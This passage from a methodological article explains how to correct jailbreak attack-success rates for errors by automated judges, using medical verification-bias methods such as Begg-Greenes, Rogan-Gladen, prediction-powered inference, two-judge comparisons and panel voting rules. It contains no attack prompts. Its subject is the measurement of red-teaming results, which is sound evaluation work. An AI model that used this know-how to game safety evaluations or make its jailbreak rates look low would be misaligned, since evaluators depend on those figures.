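Teams often use their re-checked responses to report how accurate the judge is. This is where verification bias in its original medical sense appears. The last row of the table is an estimate, which is why it contains fractions:

| | Successes | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all checked | 65 | 45 | 110 |
| Unflagged, checked | 4 | 96 | 100 |
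| Unflagged, not checked | 31.6 | 758.4 | 790 |

Among the 210 checked responses, the judge caught 65 of 69 successes, a sensitivity of 94%, and left 96 of 141 failures unflagged, a specificity of 68%. With the last row included, it caught 65 of about 101 successes, a sensitivity of 65%, and left 854 of about 899 failures unflagged, a specificity of 95%.

The judge often misses jailbreaks and rarely raises false alarms, but the uncorrected figures suggest the opposite. As in the imaging example, this is because the team checked every flagged response but only one in nine unflagged ones.

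Precision (59%) and the false omission rate (4%) need no correction, because each is calculated among responses with the same verdict. De Groot and colleagues note that in medical testing, too, these two measures stay unbiased if only the test result determines who gets checked.

### When checking depends on the truth

The correction assumes that, among responses with the same verdict, whether a response gets checked doesn't depend on whether it truly succeeded. Random sampling ensures this, but without it the assumption can easily fail.

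Suppose 200 of the 890 unflagged responses are long, and these contain 28 of the 35 missed successes. A reviewer choosing 100 responses to read might pick only long ones because they look more interesting. That reviewer would find about 14 successes, and applying 14% to all 890 would give a corrected rate of 19%. A reviewer in a hurry who read 100 short ones would find about one success, giving a corrected rate of 7.4%. The true rate is 10%, so both estimates are wrong even though they use the right formula.

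If the team recorded which responses were long and checked some long and some short ones at random, it could still correct the rate by estimating the misses separately for each group. With many recorded features, the groups become too small for this. Multiple imputation instead fills in each missing label several times with plausible values predicted from the recorded features, then combines the results. Neither method helps if the reviewer chose responses for reasons that nobody recorded. De Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from the data whether this happened, because testing it would require the missing labels.

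A random sample can also become non-random after the team draws it. Suppose a language model does the re-check and refuses to grade two of the four successes in the sample because they are very harmful. If the team drops those two, the false omission rate falls from 4% to about 2% (2 of 98), and the corrected rate falls to 8.3%. This is a practical concern, because Failure-First's grader gave no usable verdict on 585 flagged responses. A person should label such cases, or the team should report the rate twice, once counting them all as successes and once counting them all as failures.

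The correction can rely heavily on very little evidence, as it did in one medical study. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 403 men who each had three screening tests for prostate cancer. Men with at least one positive result were advised to have a biopsy. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had spotted a lesion on his scan. The correction therefore applied his result to the other 220, although he wasn't chosen at random. His biopsy was evidently clear, since the correction hardly changed the tests' sensitivity. If it had found cancer, the method would have counted the other 220 men as having cancer too.

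The precision and false omission rate in the formula also need to use the same standard of success. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of whether being able to straighten the elbow rules out a fracture. Patients who couldn't straighten it got an X-ray, while most of those who could got a follow-up phone call. When de Groot and colleagues used the 181 patients in the second group who had been X-rayed anyway, the share without a fracture fell below the 97% that the test needed. A jailbreak team would have a similar problem if people re-read the flagged responses and a cheaper model re-read the rest, because its precision would be based on human judgments and its false omission rate on the model's.

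### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Sometimes a team has no labels from the study it wants to correct, but knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a separate set of labelled responses, called a calibration set. The standard correction for this case is named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978. It takes the identity that links the expected raw rate to the true rate and solves it for the true rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, first collect the terms of that identity that contain the true rate:

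raw rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

If no attack ever succeeded, the raw rate would equal the first part, which consists entirely of false alarms. The raw rate then rises with the true rate, but more slowly, because the judge misses some successes. Subtracting the first part and dividing by the slope gives

corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

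In the example, this gives (0.11 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.65 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10, which is the true rate.

A team that uses its own audit has to put the corrected sensitivity and specificity into this formula. With the corrected values (about 65% and 95%), Rogan-Gladen gives 10.06%, exactly the same as Begg and Greenes. With the uncorrected 94% and 68%, it gives (0.11 + 0.681 − 1) / 0.623, or −34%. A success rate can't be negative, so the team can at least see that there is a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 32% of failures and catches 94% of successes would be very unlikely to flag only 11% of responses.

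That warning disappears if the software changes negative results to zero. Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at 0 and 1, and *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task, does the same with its corrected rates. A corrected rate of exactly 0% may therefore have been negative originally, which is worth checking. Because its judge flags too much, *ScopeBench* sensibly keeps the uncorrected estimate as one of its main results and reports the Rogan-Gladen figures only as a check on how far judge errors could change the result.

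### How uncertain the Rogan-Gladen estimate is

The estimate depends on three measured quantities, and its standard error includes a term for each:

standard error = √[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁ ] / (se + sp − 1)

Here r is the raw rate among n responses, t is the corrected rate, and se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ true successes and m₀ true failures.

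*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's original confidence interval, which relies on a normal approximation, is known to perform poorly. Lee and colleagues instead use Lang and Reiczigel's 2014 interval. It keeps the structure above but adds one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to the counts used to estimate sensitivity, and does the same for specificity. It also adds about two successes and two failures to the raw count and shifts the centre slightly. These adjustments keep the interval from becoming too narrow when the calibration set is small or contains no errors. In simulations with 200 calibration labels, the interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

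Suppose the example's 65% sensitivity and 95% specificity came from a calibration set of 100 successes and 100 failures. The Lang-Reiczigel interval is then 0.8% to 16.7%, about twice as wide as the interval from the audit, which used 210 labels. Nearly 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. Most attempts fail, so an error in specificity affects about 900 responses, whereas an error in sensitivity affects about 100.

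Labelling more failures narrows the interval. For this judge and raw rate, the allocation rule from Lee and colleagues gives about three failures for every success. With 151 failures and 49 successes, the interval is 2.7% to 16.4%.

Edwards and colleagues give an example from a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The specificity came from a separate study of only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If that one person had tested negative, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%. If a second person had tested positive, it would have been below zero.

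### Judges that barely tell success from failure

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags successes and failures at the same rate. A judge that flags 30% of both produces a raw rate of 30% whatever the true rate is, so no correction can recover the true rate from its verdicts.

When Youden's index is close to zero, the formula still gives an answer, but small errors in the inputs can change it greatly. Qwen2.5-3B, the worst judge in Gao's tests, caught 16 of 270 successes and raised 2 false alarms among 326 failures, so its index is 0.053. Combining these figures with its raw rate of 3.0% gives the correct 45% because they all come from the same responses. If its error rates had come from a separate calibration set of the same size, 5 false alarms instead of 2 would have given a corrected rate of 34%. Catching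 12 successes instead of 16 would have given 63%. For the HarmBench classifier, whose index is 0.81, three extra false alarms would lower the corrected rate by less than one percentage point.

Jailbreak judges can realistically have a low index. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges averaged about 57% accuracy on a set that was half harmful and half harmless, which corresponds to an index of about 0.14. Dividing by 0.14 would multiply any error in the numerator by about seven. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting the index with a confidence interval before trusting any corrected rate. In one of Fiedler's tests on biology questions, the index was close to zero for one model's answers, and the Rogan-Gladen intervals covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

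If the question is only whether a model stays below a fixed limit, the team can avoid the division. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit on the true rate into a limit on the raw rate:

raw limit = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × true limit

For the judge in the example, a true limit of 5% becomes a raw limit of 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 8%, so a model with a raw rate of 11% would not pass. Converting the limit avoids impossible estimates, but it can't make a poor judge informative. With a Youden's index of 0.05, raising the true limit from 5% to 25% would raise the raw limit by only one percentage point.

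### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023 as a general way to combine many machine predictions with a few human labels. To estimate a success rate with PPI, researchers first calculate the judge's raw rate on the unlabelled responses. They then use a random labelled sample to measure how far the judge's rate is too high or too low, and correct the raw rate by that amount.

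Suppose people label 200 of the 1,000 responses at random and find 19 successes, or 9.5%. The judge flagged 21 of the same 200, or 10.5%, so it overstated the rate on this sample by one percentage point. It flagged 89 of the other 800 responses, or 11.1%. The PPI estimate is 11.1% − 1.0%, or 10.1%. This method doesn't require estimates of the judge's sensitivity or specificity, because the correction depends only on the difference between false alarms and misses.

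Plain PPI relies fully on the judge, which is unwise if the judge is poor. A later version, PPI++, gives the judge an adjustable weight:

estimate = labelled success rate + weight × (raw rate on unlabelled responses − raw rate on labelled responses)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The researchers choose the weight that gives the most precise estimate. Here that weight is about 0.44, which gives an estimate of 9.8%. Fiedler points out that the best weight approaches zero as Youden's index does. The estimate is then no worse than one from a small human-labelled sample, whereas Rogan-Gladen becomes unusable.

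The simple version of PPI needs a sample drawn at random from all the responses. The team's audit instead covered 110 flagged and 100 unflagged responses, so the judge had flagged 110 of the 210, but only 69 were successes. Subtracting that difference in rates from the raw rate would give −8.5%. Weighting each response by the inverse of its chance of selection brings the estimate back to 10.1%.

### Why two papers recommend different methods

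Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan-Gladen estimator for correcting automated judges, but Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) rank it last in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The two groups agree on the mathematics but assume different kinds of labelled data.

Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled responses are a random sample of the ones under study. Under that assumption, they prove that, with large samples, ordinary PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and PPI++ with the best weight is more precise still. PPI++ with that weight matches the most precise estimator possible in this setting. For yes-or-no verdicts, that estimator is the judge's precision times the flagged share plus its false omission rate times the unflagged share, which is the Begg and Greenes formula.

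They also tested the methods on human votes comparing pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes as labels, or about 40 to 50 per comparison. The 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is wide enough to give almost no information. Lee and colleagues got much narrower Rogan-Gladen intervals, 18 to 27 points, on votes from the same website, but they used different judges and calculated the intervals differently.

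For the 1,000-response example, large-sample formulas, mainly those of Chen and colleagues, give these standard errors for the success rate:

| Labels | Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 210 at random | Human labels alone | 2.1 |
| 210 at random | PPI | 2.2 |
| 210 at random | PPI++ or Begg and Greenes | 1.8 |
| 210 at random | Rogan-Gladen | 3.5 |
| All 110 flagged and 100 unflagged | Begg and Greenes | 1.9 |

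Plain PPI is slightly worse than ignoring the judge, and Rogan-Gladen is much worse. Lee and colleagues likewise report that, for all seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes, using the human labels directly would have been more precise than using them to correct the judge. But on an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to be worthwhile.

Rogan-Gladen is imprecise because it uses the labelled set only to estimate the judge's error rates on successes and failures, and ignores how common successes were in that set. If the labelled set is a random sample of the study's own responses, this discards useful information. But if the labels come from somewhere else, the share of successes among them could be misleading, and ignoring it is an advantage. Lee and colleagues have this second case in mind, since they expect teams to label a calibration set once and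 reuse it on new data with a different true rate.

Suppose the team labelled an earlier batch of attempts with a true rate of 10%, then applied the results to a new batch with a true rate of 40%. The judge's sensitivity is still 65% and its specificity 95%, so the raw rate in the new batch is 29%:

| Method | Estimate for the new batch |
|---|---|
| Begg and Greenes, with the old precision and false omission rate | 19.9% |
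| PPI, with the old difference | 28.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen, with the old sensitivity and specificity | 40.0% |

The first estimate is less than half the true rate because precision and the false omission rate both depend on how often attacks succeed. Precision rose from 59% in the old batch to 90% in the new one, and the false omission rate rose from 4% to 20%. Chen and colleagues leave this kind of change to future work.

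Rogan-Gladen works here only because the example keeps the judge's sensitivity and specificity constant. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these may change with the length, style or type of the responses. FAR.AI's judge missed 11% of successful cyberattack jailbreaks but 33% of successful biology jailbreaks. If a team used the sensitivity measured on biology to correct the cyberattack rate, it would estimate a true rate of 20% as about 27%, assuming the judge's specificity was 97.7% for both. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a judge's error rates may also vary between attack methods, and Fiedler found that they can differ sharply between target models.

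Lee and colleagues are right that Rogan-Gladen can handle a change in how often attacks succeed. But in jailbreak research, a new attack or model usually also changes the content of the responses, which their result doesn't cover. Fiedler shows that PPI++ doesn't solve this problem either, because adapting it to reuse labels from another model turns it into Rogan-Gladen.

### Matching the method to the labels

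The Begg and Greenes correction is the natural choice for a team that re-checked its flagged responses and then randomly sampled the unflagged ones. It uses the labels the team already has, needs no outside estimate of the judge's accuracy, and gives sensible results even if the judge is poor. If the sample contains only a few successes, the confidence interval should come from an exact binomial calculation or a similar method.

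If the team instead labelled a random sample of all its responses, Begg and Greenes and PPI++ will give nearly the same answer, so it can use whichever its software supports. PPI++ has an advantage when the judge gives scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. In simulations with a three-level score, Chen and colleagues got narrower intervals than PPI++ by estimating the average true outcome separately at each level when the relationship between score and outcome wasn't a straight line.

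Rogan-Gladen is mainly useful when the only labels come from another dataset, or when someone chose the labelled responses because they were known successes or failures. Even then, the team should label a few dozen of its own responses to see whether the judge makes similar errors on them, although a sample that small can reveal only large differences. If the judge has a low Youden's index, labelling a few hundred of the study's own responses will usually give a better estimate than any correction based on old labels.

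Whichever method a team uses, it should publish how many responses were flagged and unflagged, how many of each it checked, and how many of those were successes. In the example, 110 responses were flagged and 890 were not. The team checked all 110 flagged responses and found 65 successes, then checked 100 unflagged responses and found 4. If the team also states that it randomly chose which unflagged responses to check, a reader can use these six numbers to recalculate the corrected rate, its interval and the judge's accuracy.

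## What can be said when no unflagged response was checked

Most readers of a jailbreak study can't audit it. They may know how many responses the judge flagged and how many flags the re-check upheld, but the Begg and Greenes correction also needs a false omission rate. Day and colleagues note that the method works only if someone has checked at least some of the negative cases.

The published counts still put limits on the true rate. A reader can narrow those limits by using an estimate of the judge's sensitivity from another study, and learn more if two judges scored the same responses. The calculations below still assume that the re-check makes no errors.

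### What the counts alone allow

In the 1,000-response example, the re-check upheld 65 flags and rejected 45. The 890 unflagged responses could all be failures, or they could all be successes. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 65 in 1,000 to 955 in 1,000, or 6.5% to 95.5%. In general,

confirmed rate ≤ true rate ≤ confirmed rate + unflagged share

The upper limit is so high because the 45 rejected flags are the only responses that anyone has shown to be failures.

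Kosinski and Barnhart applied the same reasoning to medical tests in 2003, as Alonzo (2014) explains in *Verification Bias*. They considered every possible number of diseased people among those nobody had checked, and worked out the sensitivity and specificity that each number implied. They called the resulting set of values the test ignorance region. Here are four points from that region for the jailbreak example:

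| Successes among the 890 unflagged | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5% | 100% | 95.2% |
| 35 | 10.0% | 65.0% | 95.0% |
| 309 | 37.4% | 17.4% | 92.8% |
| 890 | 95.5% | 6.8% | 0% |

All four rows produce the same 110 flags and the same 65 confirmed successes, so the study's data can't favour one over another.

The data rule out some combinations of sensitivity and specificity. For example, the judge cannot have both a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, the values calculated from the 110 checked responses alone. If the judge missed nothing, all 890 unflagged responses were failures, and its specificity was 95.2%. Alonzo gives an example from a study of heart scans, where the sensitivity and specificity calculated from checked patients alone were incompatible with the study's own counts.

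The width of the range equals the share of responses left unflagged, so a judge that flags more responses gives a narrower range. The true rate on the 596 HarmBench responses was 45.3%. A perfect re-check of Qwen2.5-7B's 50 flags would put it between 7.9% and 99.5%, and a perfect re-check of the keyword rule's 385 flags would put it between 40.8% and 76.2%.

Empty replies also narrow the range. In Franco's TAP campaign against Fable 5, the confirmed rate was 5.0%. Nearly half of the attempts returned no text, and counting them as failures lowers the upper limit from about 97% to about 48%.

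We can also lower the limit by assuming that the judge does better than chance, meaning that a flagged response is more likely to be a success than an unflagged one. The true rate is a weighted average of precision and the false omission rate, so under this assumption it must be lower than precision. In the example, this reduces the upper limit from 95.5% to 59.1%, which is still too high to be much use.

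### Why multiplying by precision doesn't help

Multiplying the raw rate by the judge's precision, as Gao recommends, also gave 6.5% in the example. The definitions show why this "expected ASR", as *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls it, only gives the lower limit again:

raw rate × precision
= P(flagged) × P(success, given flagged)
= P(flagged and success)
= sensitivity × true rate

The last line is the expected confirmed rate. If researchers estimate precision from a random sample of their flags, the product varies from sample to sample, but on average it equals the confirmed rate. The false omission rate doesn't appear in the calculation, so the result is the same whether the judge missed 10 successes or 500.

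Reporting both a confirmed rate and a precision-corrected rate therefore adds no evidence about missed successes. Applying the correction to a rate that has already been re-checked would also remove the same false alarms twice, wrongly reducing the 6.5% in the example to 3.8%.

Taking the precision from another dataset causes a different problem, because precision depends on how often attacks succeed. Gao measured a precision of 0.835 for the HarmBench classifier on data where 45% of responses were successes. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the classifier would flag about 17.6% of responses from a model with a true attack success rate of 2%. Multiplying that flag rate by 0.835 would give an estimate of 14.7%, about seven times the true rate. The classifier's actual precision on that model would be about 11%.

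### Borrowing a sensitivity

Since the confirmed rate is sensitivity times the true rate, dividing it by the judge's sensitivity gives the true rate. A reader who doesn't know the sensitivity can try values from other studies. This table does so for the example, using the four judges that Gao tested against human labels:

| Borrowed sensitivity | Judge it comes from | Implied true rate | Implied false omission rate |
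|---|---|---|---|
| 97.4% | HarmBench classifier | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| 65% | Phi-3.5-mini | 10.0% | 3.9% |
| 17.4% | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 34.7% |
| 5.9% | Qwen2.5-3B | 110% | Impossible |

The last row is impossible because the counts rule out any sensitivity below 6.8%. The other three rows are compatible with the data.

If the researchers have published their transcripts, a reader can use the last column to test the estimates by checking a random sample of 20 unflagged responses. If the 37.4% estimate is right, the false omission rate is 34.7% and the sample will almost certainly contain a success. If the reader finds none, that estimate is very unlikely to be right. The sample would be a weak test of the 10% estimate, because at a false omission rate of 3.9% there is a 45% chance that it contains no successes.

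Low sensitivities are especially risky to borrow from another study, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in it. Qwen2.5-7B detected 47 of 270 successes, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 13% to 22%. The implied true rate would range from 29% to 49%, even if the judge behaved identically in both studies.

A borrowed sensitivity figure is easiest to defend when it comes from the same judge, with the same prompt and cut-off score, applied to similar responses under the same definition of success. Even then, the subject of the requests can matter. For example, dividing 6.5% by the sensitivity of FAR.AI's judge gives 7.3% using its figure for cyberattacks and 9.7% using its figure for biology.

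Matching only the attack or only the target model isn't enough either, because the judges' accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* depended on the combination of the two.

The study that supplies the sensitivity must also have labelled some unflagged responses. Otherwise its own figure has verification bias, and dividing by it corrects too little. The heart-scan study that Alonzo describes shows how large this error can be. Of 487 patients, 80 had abnormal scans, and if the checked patients were typical, about 69 of those 80 had coronary artery disease, or 14.1% of all the patients. Dividing 14.1% by the uncorrected sensitivity of 74.1% gives a prevalence of 19%, while dividing it by the corrected 24.0% gives 59%. The 59% may be too high, because it assumes that the 28 patients with normal scans who had further tests were typical of all 407 with normal scans. Doctors may have chosen those 28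 because they seemed ill.

Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single corrected figure. A reader could report that at least 6.5% of attempts succeeded, and that the true rate was between 6.7% and 10% if the judge's sensitivity was between 65% and 97.4%. The reader should also say where those two sensitivities came from. The ends of the range come from two different assumptions, so it isn't a confidence interval and its midpoint isn't a best estimate. If the only available sensitivities come from very different judges or responses, reporting only the lower limit of 6.5% is better.

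The calculation also works backwards, giving the judge sensitivity that a claimed success rate requires. If a developer claims that fewer than 8% of attempts succeed and the confirmed rate is 6.5%, the claim can be true only if the judge's sensitivity is above 6.5/8, or about 81%. The reader can then check whether there is any evidence that the judge is that sensitive.

### Comparing two judges on the same responses

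Medical researchers often compare two screening tests by giving everyone both, then using the reference standard only on people who test positive on at least one. They therefore don't know how many cases both tests missed. Pepe and Alonzo (2001) explain that such a study can't measure either test's sensitivity but can measure the ratio of the two sensitivities. They compare this to case-control studies, which can show that smokers have several times the risk of a disease without showing what anyone's risk is.

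The ratio is available because both tests face the same cases. For two jailbreak judges, A and B, the unknown true rate cancels:

confirmed rate with A / confirmed rate with B
= (sensitivity of A × true rate) / (sensitivity of B × true rate)
= sensitivity of A / sensitivity of B

The prostate study by Day and colleagues illustrates this with real data. Biopsies found 16 significant cancers, of which MRI had detected 14 and the PSA test 6, so MRI was about 2.3 times as sensitive. If another ten cancers had been hiding among the 220 unbiopsied men who tested negative on everything, MRI's sensitivity would have been 54% instead of 88%, and PSA's 23% instead of 38%. The ratio would still have been 2.3. (It could change if the 17 men who tested positive but skipped the biopsy were unusual.)

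Now suppose a second judge, B, scores the 1,000 responses in the running example, and the team re-checks every response that either judge flagged:

| Flagged by | Upheld | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 58 | 30 |
| A only | 7 | 15 |
| B only | 22 | 40 |
| Neither | 828 responses, none checked | |

Judge A has 65 confirmed successes, as before, and judge B has 80. The ratio of A's sensitivity to B's is therefore 65/80, or 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.94. The evidence for a difference comes from the 29 confirmed successes that only one judge flagged, of which A flagged 7 and B flagged 22. If the judges were equally sensitive, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time.

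The second judge also narrows the possible range of the true rate. The two judges together found 87 successes, so the true rate is at least 8.7%, up from 6.5%. A's sensitivity is therefore at most 65/87, or 75%, and B's is at most 80/87, or 92%. With judge A alone, the data were compatible with A having a sensitivity of 100%.

Readers can use these results to check sensitivities borrowed from published tests. The results rule out dividing by 97.4% for either judge. If published tests put A's sensitivity at 65% and B's at 80%, the two figures fit the observed ratio, and each implies a true rate of 10%. A mismatch would show that at least one figure doesn't apply to these responses, but a match is weaker evidence, because sensitivities of 50% and 62% fit the ratio equally well and imply a true rate of about 13%.

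This method doesn't work if the second judge scores only the responses that the first judge flagged, as in a one-sided re-check. Judge B would score A's 110 flagged responses but not the 22 successes that A missed. For the same reason, the panel's verdicts in Franco's study can't show how the scorer's sensitivity compares with the panel's.

The judges don't have to score the same responses if researchers randomly divide the responses between them. In *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests in nonblinded randomized paired screen-positive trials*, van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021) credit Schatzkin and colleagues with showing that the ratio of detected cases remains valid for separate groups if the disease is equally common in both. Random assignment makes the groups similar at first, but dropouts can make them differ. In a cervical screening trial they analysed, more women withdrew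 when assigned the more burdensome test, and those women may have had a higher risk of disease. A judge that refuses to grade the most harmful responses could cause the same problem. Comparing confirmed rates from two papers that tested different models is even less reliable, because there is no reason to expect the models' true rates to be equal.

A more sensitive judge usually produces more false positives. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests when individuals negative on both tests are not verified* measures this tradeoff as the number of extra false positives per extra true positive, which can be calculated from the same counts. Switching from A to B adds 25 false positives and 15 true positives, a ratio of about 1.7. This ratio depends on the true attack success rate. If only 2% of attempts succeeded and the judges' sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would be about nine.

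Teams can also combine the two judges, re-checking a response if either judge flags it or only if both do. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, compares these rules using invented data on CT and MRI scans for lung cancer. Accepting a positive result from either scan found 35 cancers with 26 false positives, while requiring both found 14 cancers with 4 false positives. For the two jailbreak judges, the "either" rule finds 87 successes with 85 false alarms, and the "both" rule finds 58 successes with 30 false alarms. The re-check will remove the false alarms in both cases, so the "either" rule is the better first stage if the team has the capacity for 172 re-checks instead of 88.

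### Using the overlap to estimate the true rate

Calculating the true rate from the ratio requires an assumption about the responses that neither judge flagged. One option is to assume that none of them were successful jailbreaks. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology*, a study that gave women three tests, assumed that almost nobody who tested negative on all three had the disease, and so reported absolute sensitivities as well as ratios. In the jailbreak example, the same assumption would give a true rate of 8.7%.

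Another option is capture-recapture, which Böhning and Patilea (2008) apply to pairs of screening tests with only the positives verified. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Here, judge B flagged 80 confirmed successes, and judge A also flagged 58 of them, or 72.5%. If A flagged the same share of all successes, its 65 confirmed successes would be 72.5% of the total, which makes the total about 90 and the true rate 9.0%.

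This simple version requires the judges to be independent, meaning that A is equally likely to catch a success whether or not B catches it. The judges in this example aren't independent. Of the 100 actual successes, A catches 65 and B catches 80, so if they were independent, both would catch about 52 of the same successes. They both catch 58, because some successes are easier to recognise than others. The extra overlap makes A look more sensitive than it is, so the estimate is too low.

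Real judges share mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured each judge's accuracy on the responses that all the other judges got wrong. Three judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of those responses. If judges also tend to miss the same jailbreaks, capture-recapture will usually underestimate the true rate. Pairing judges that work in very different ways, such as a keyword rule and a trained classifier, might reduce the problem, but confirming that would require labels for responses that neither flagged.

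## Allowing for mistakes in the re-check itself

The calculations so far assume that the re-check is always right. Dropping that assumption takes two more numbers. One is the share of true flags (flagged responses that really are successes) that the re-check upholds, and the other is the share of false flags that it upholds by mistake. The formula becomes

confirmed rate = share of true flags upheld × sensitivity × true rate
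+ share of false flags upheld × (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

In the 1,000-response example, the judge flagged 65 successes and 45 failures. A re-check that confirms 90% of those successes and 20% of those failures confirms 58.5 + 9 = 67.5 responses on average, a rate of 6.75%, compared with 6.5% for a perfect re-check. The two rates are close because the re-check's errors nearly cancel. It wrongly rejects 6.5 successes and wrongly confirms 9 failures on average.

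A far worse re-check would give almost the same confirmed rate. If it upheld 70% of the true flags and 56% of the false ones, barely better than chance, the rate would be 7.1%, but more than a third of the jailbreaks it confirmed would be failed attacks. A plausible confirmed rate is therefore no evidence that the re-check works.

### When the confirmed rate is too high

With a perfect re-check, the confirmed rate can't exceed the true rate. With a fallible one it can, if the false flags it upholds outnumber all the successes left out of the count. In the example, 9 false flags get through, while 41.5 successes are left out (35 that the judge missed and 6.5 that the re-check rejected), so the rate is still too low. Setting the two equal and solving for the true rate gives the point where the bias changes direction:

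false flags upheld × (1 − specificity) / [false flags upheld × (1 − specificity) + 1 − true flags upheld × sensitivity]

Here that is 0.01 / 0.425, or about 2.4%. Below it, the confirmed rate is too high on average:

| True rate | Confirmed rate, perfect re-check | Confirmed rate, fallible re-check |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.65% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 3.25% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 6.75% |
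| 40% | 26.0% | 24.0% |

A model that never complied would still have a confirmed rate of 1%, so the confirmed rate isn't a safe lower bound for very robust models.

A very low confirmed rate limits how many false confirmations there can be. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the panel confirmed 17 of 46,956 attempts that used fixed disguises against Fable 5. Even if all 17 were mistakes, the scorer and panel together would have counted only about one in 2,800 failed attempts as a success. This error rate may be higher for other attacks, which can produce more borderline responses.

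Teams need to measure the two shares on flagged responses, because one judge has already misclassified every false flag, which makes false flags harder to classify than ordinary refusals. A team that knows both shares can apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to the flags alone. In the example, the re-check upheld 61.4% of flags, and (0.614 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) gives 59.1%, the judge's actual precision.

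An audit of unflagged responses is more sensitive to false alarms, because nearly all of those responses are failures. Suppose the re-check catches 90% of the missed successes but wrongly counts 2% of the unflagged failures as successes. The Begg and Greenes correction would then give an average attack success rate of 11.6% instead of 10%. If the re-check wrongly counted 20% of the unflagged failures, the average would be 27%.

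### How the voting rule sets the rate

When the re-check is a panel, its voting rule changes both shares at once. Franco kept each judge's verdict on every flagged attempt, which makes it possible to see the rate under any rule. The rates below cover the two attacks that all three models faced, TAP and PAP, with 15,652 attempts per model:

| Judges who must call the response harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
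|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 (the rule used) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

For Opus 4.8, the loosest rule gives a rate 7.6 times as high as the strictest. Sampling error is much smaller. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 5.76% would be about 5.4% to 6.1%.

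The rates fall so sharply at the strict end largely because one judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is much stricter than the rest. It labeled 20.0% of the 6,840 flagged attempts harmful, compared with 58.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 59.2% for Grok 4.6, 66.0% for Qwen3.8 Max and 66.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. The other four agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of attempts, but with Gemini on only 53% to 59%.

Gemini upheld about 1,370 flags, while the panel confirmed 3,217 jailbreaks. At least 57% of the confirmed jailbreaks must therefore have been rejected by Gemini and upheld by all four other judges. Requiring unanimity would exclude these because of Gemini's rejection alone.

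A lenient judge can distort a vote too. An earlier version of the study used three judges, one of which upheld 99% to 100% of flags. According to Franco, this reduced the panel's decision to a single vote.

The low unanimous rate doesn't show that the other confirmations were wrong. Suppose five judges each uphold 90% of true flags and 20% of false ones, and their errors are independent. In the 1,000-response example, the confirmed rate would be 9.5% if confirmation required at least one vote, 6.7% if it required three, 6.0% if it required four and 3.8% if it required all five. Requiring all five votes removes nearly every false flag but also rejects 41% of the true ones. A team needs reference labels for some of the flagged responses to choose between these rules, and Franco's study doesn't have such labels at scale.

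### Retesting only the disagreements

Medical laboratories use a form of selective re-check called discrepant analysis. They run a new test and an established one on every specimen, then use a third test only where the first two disagree. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that this usually overstates how well a test performs. Alula Hadgu and William Miller also criticised the practice in the 1990s.

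The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, advises against it. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 people:

| New test | Established test | People | Truly have the condition | Retested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | No |
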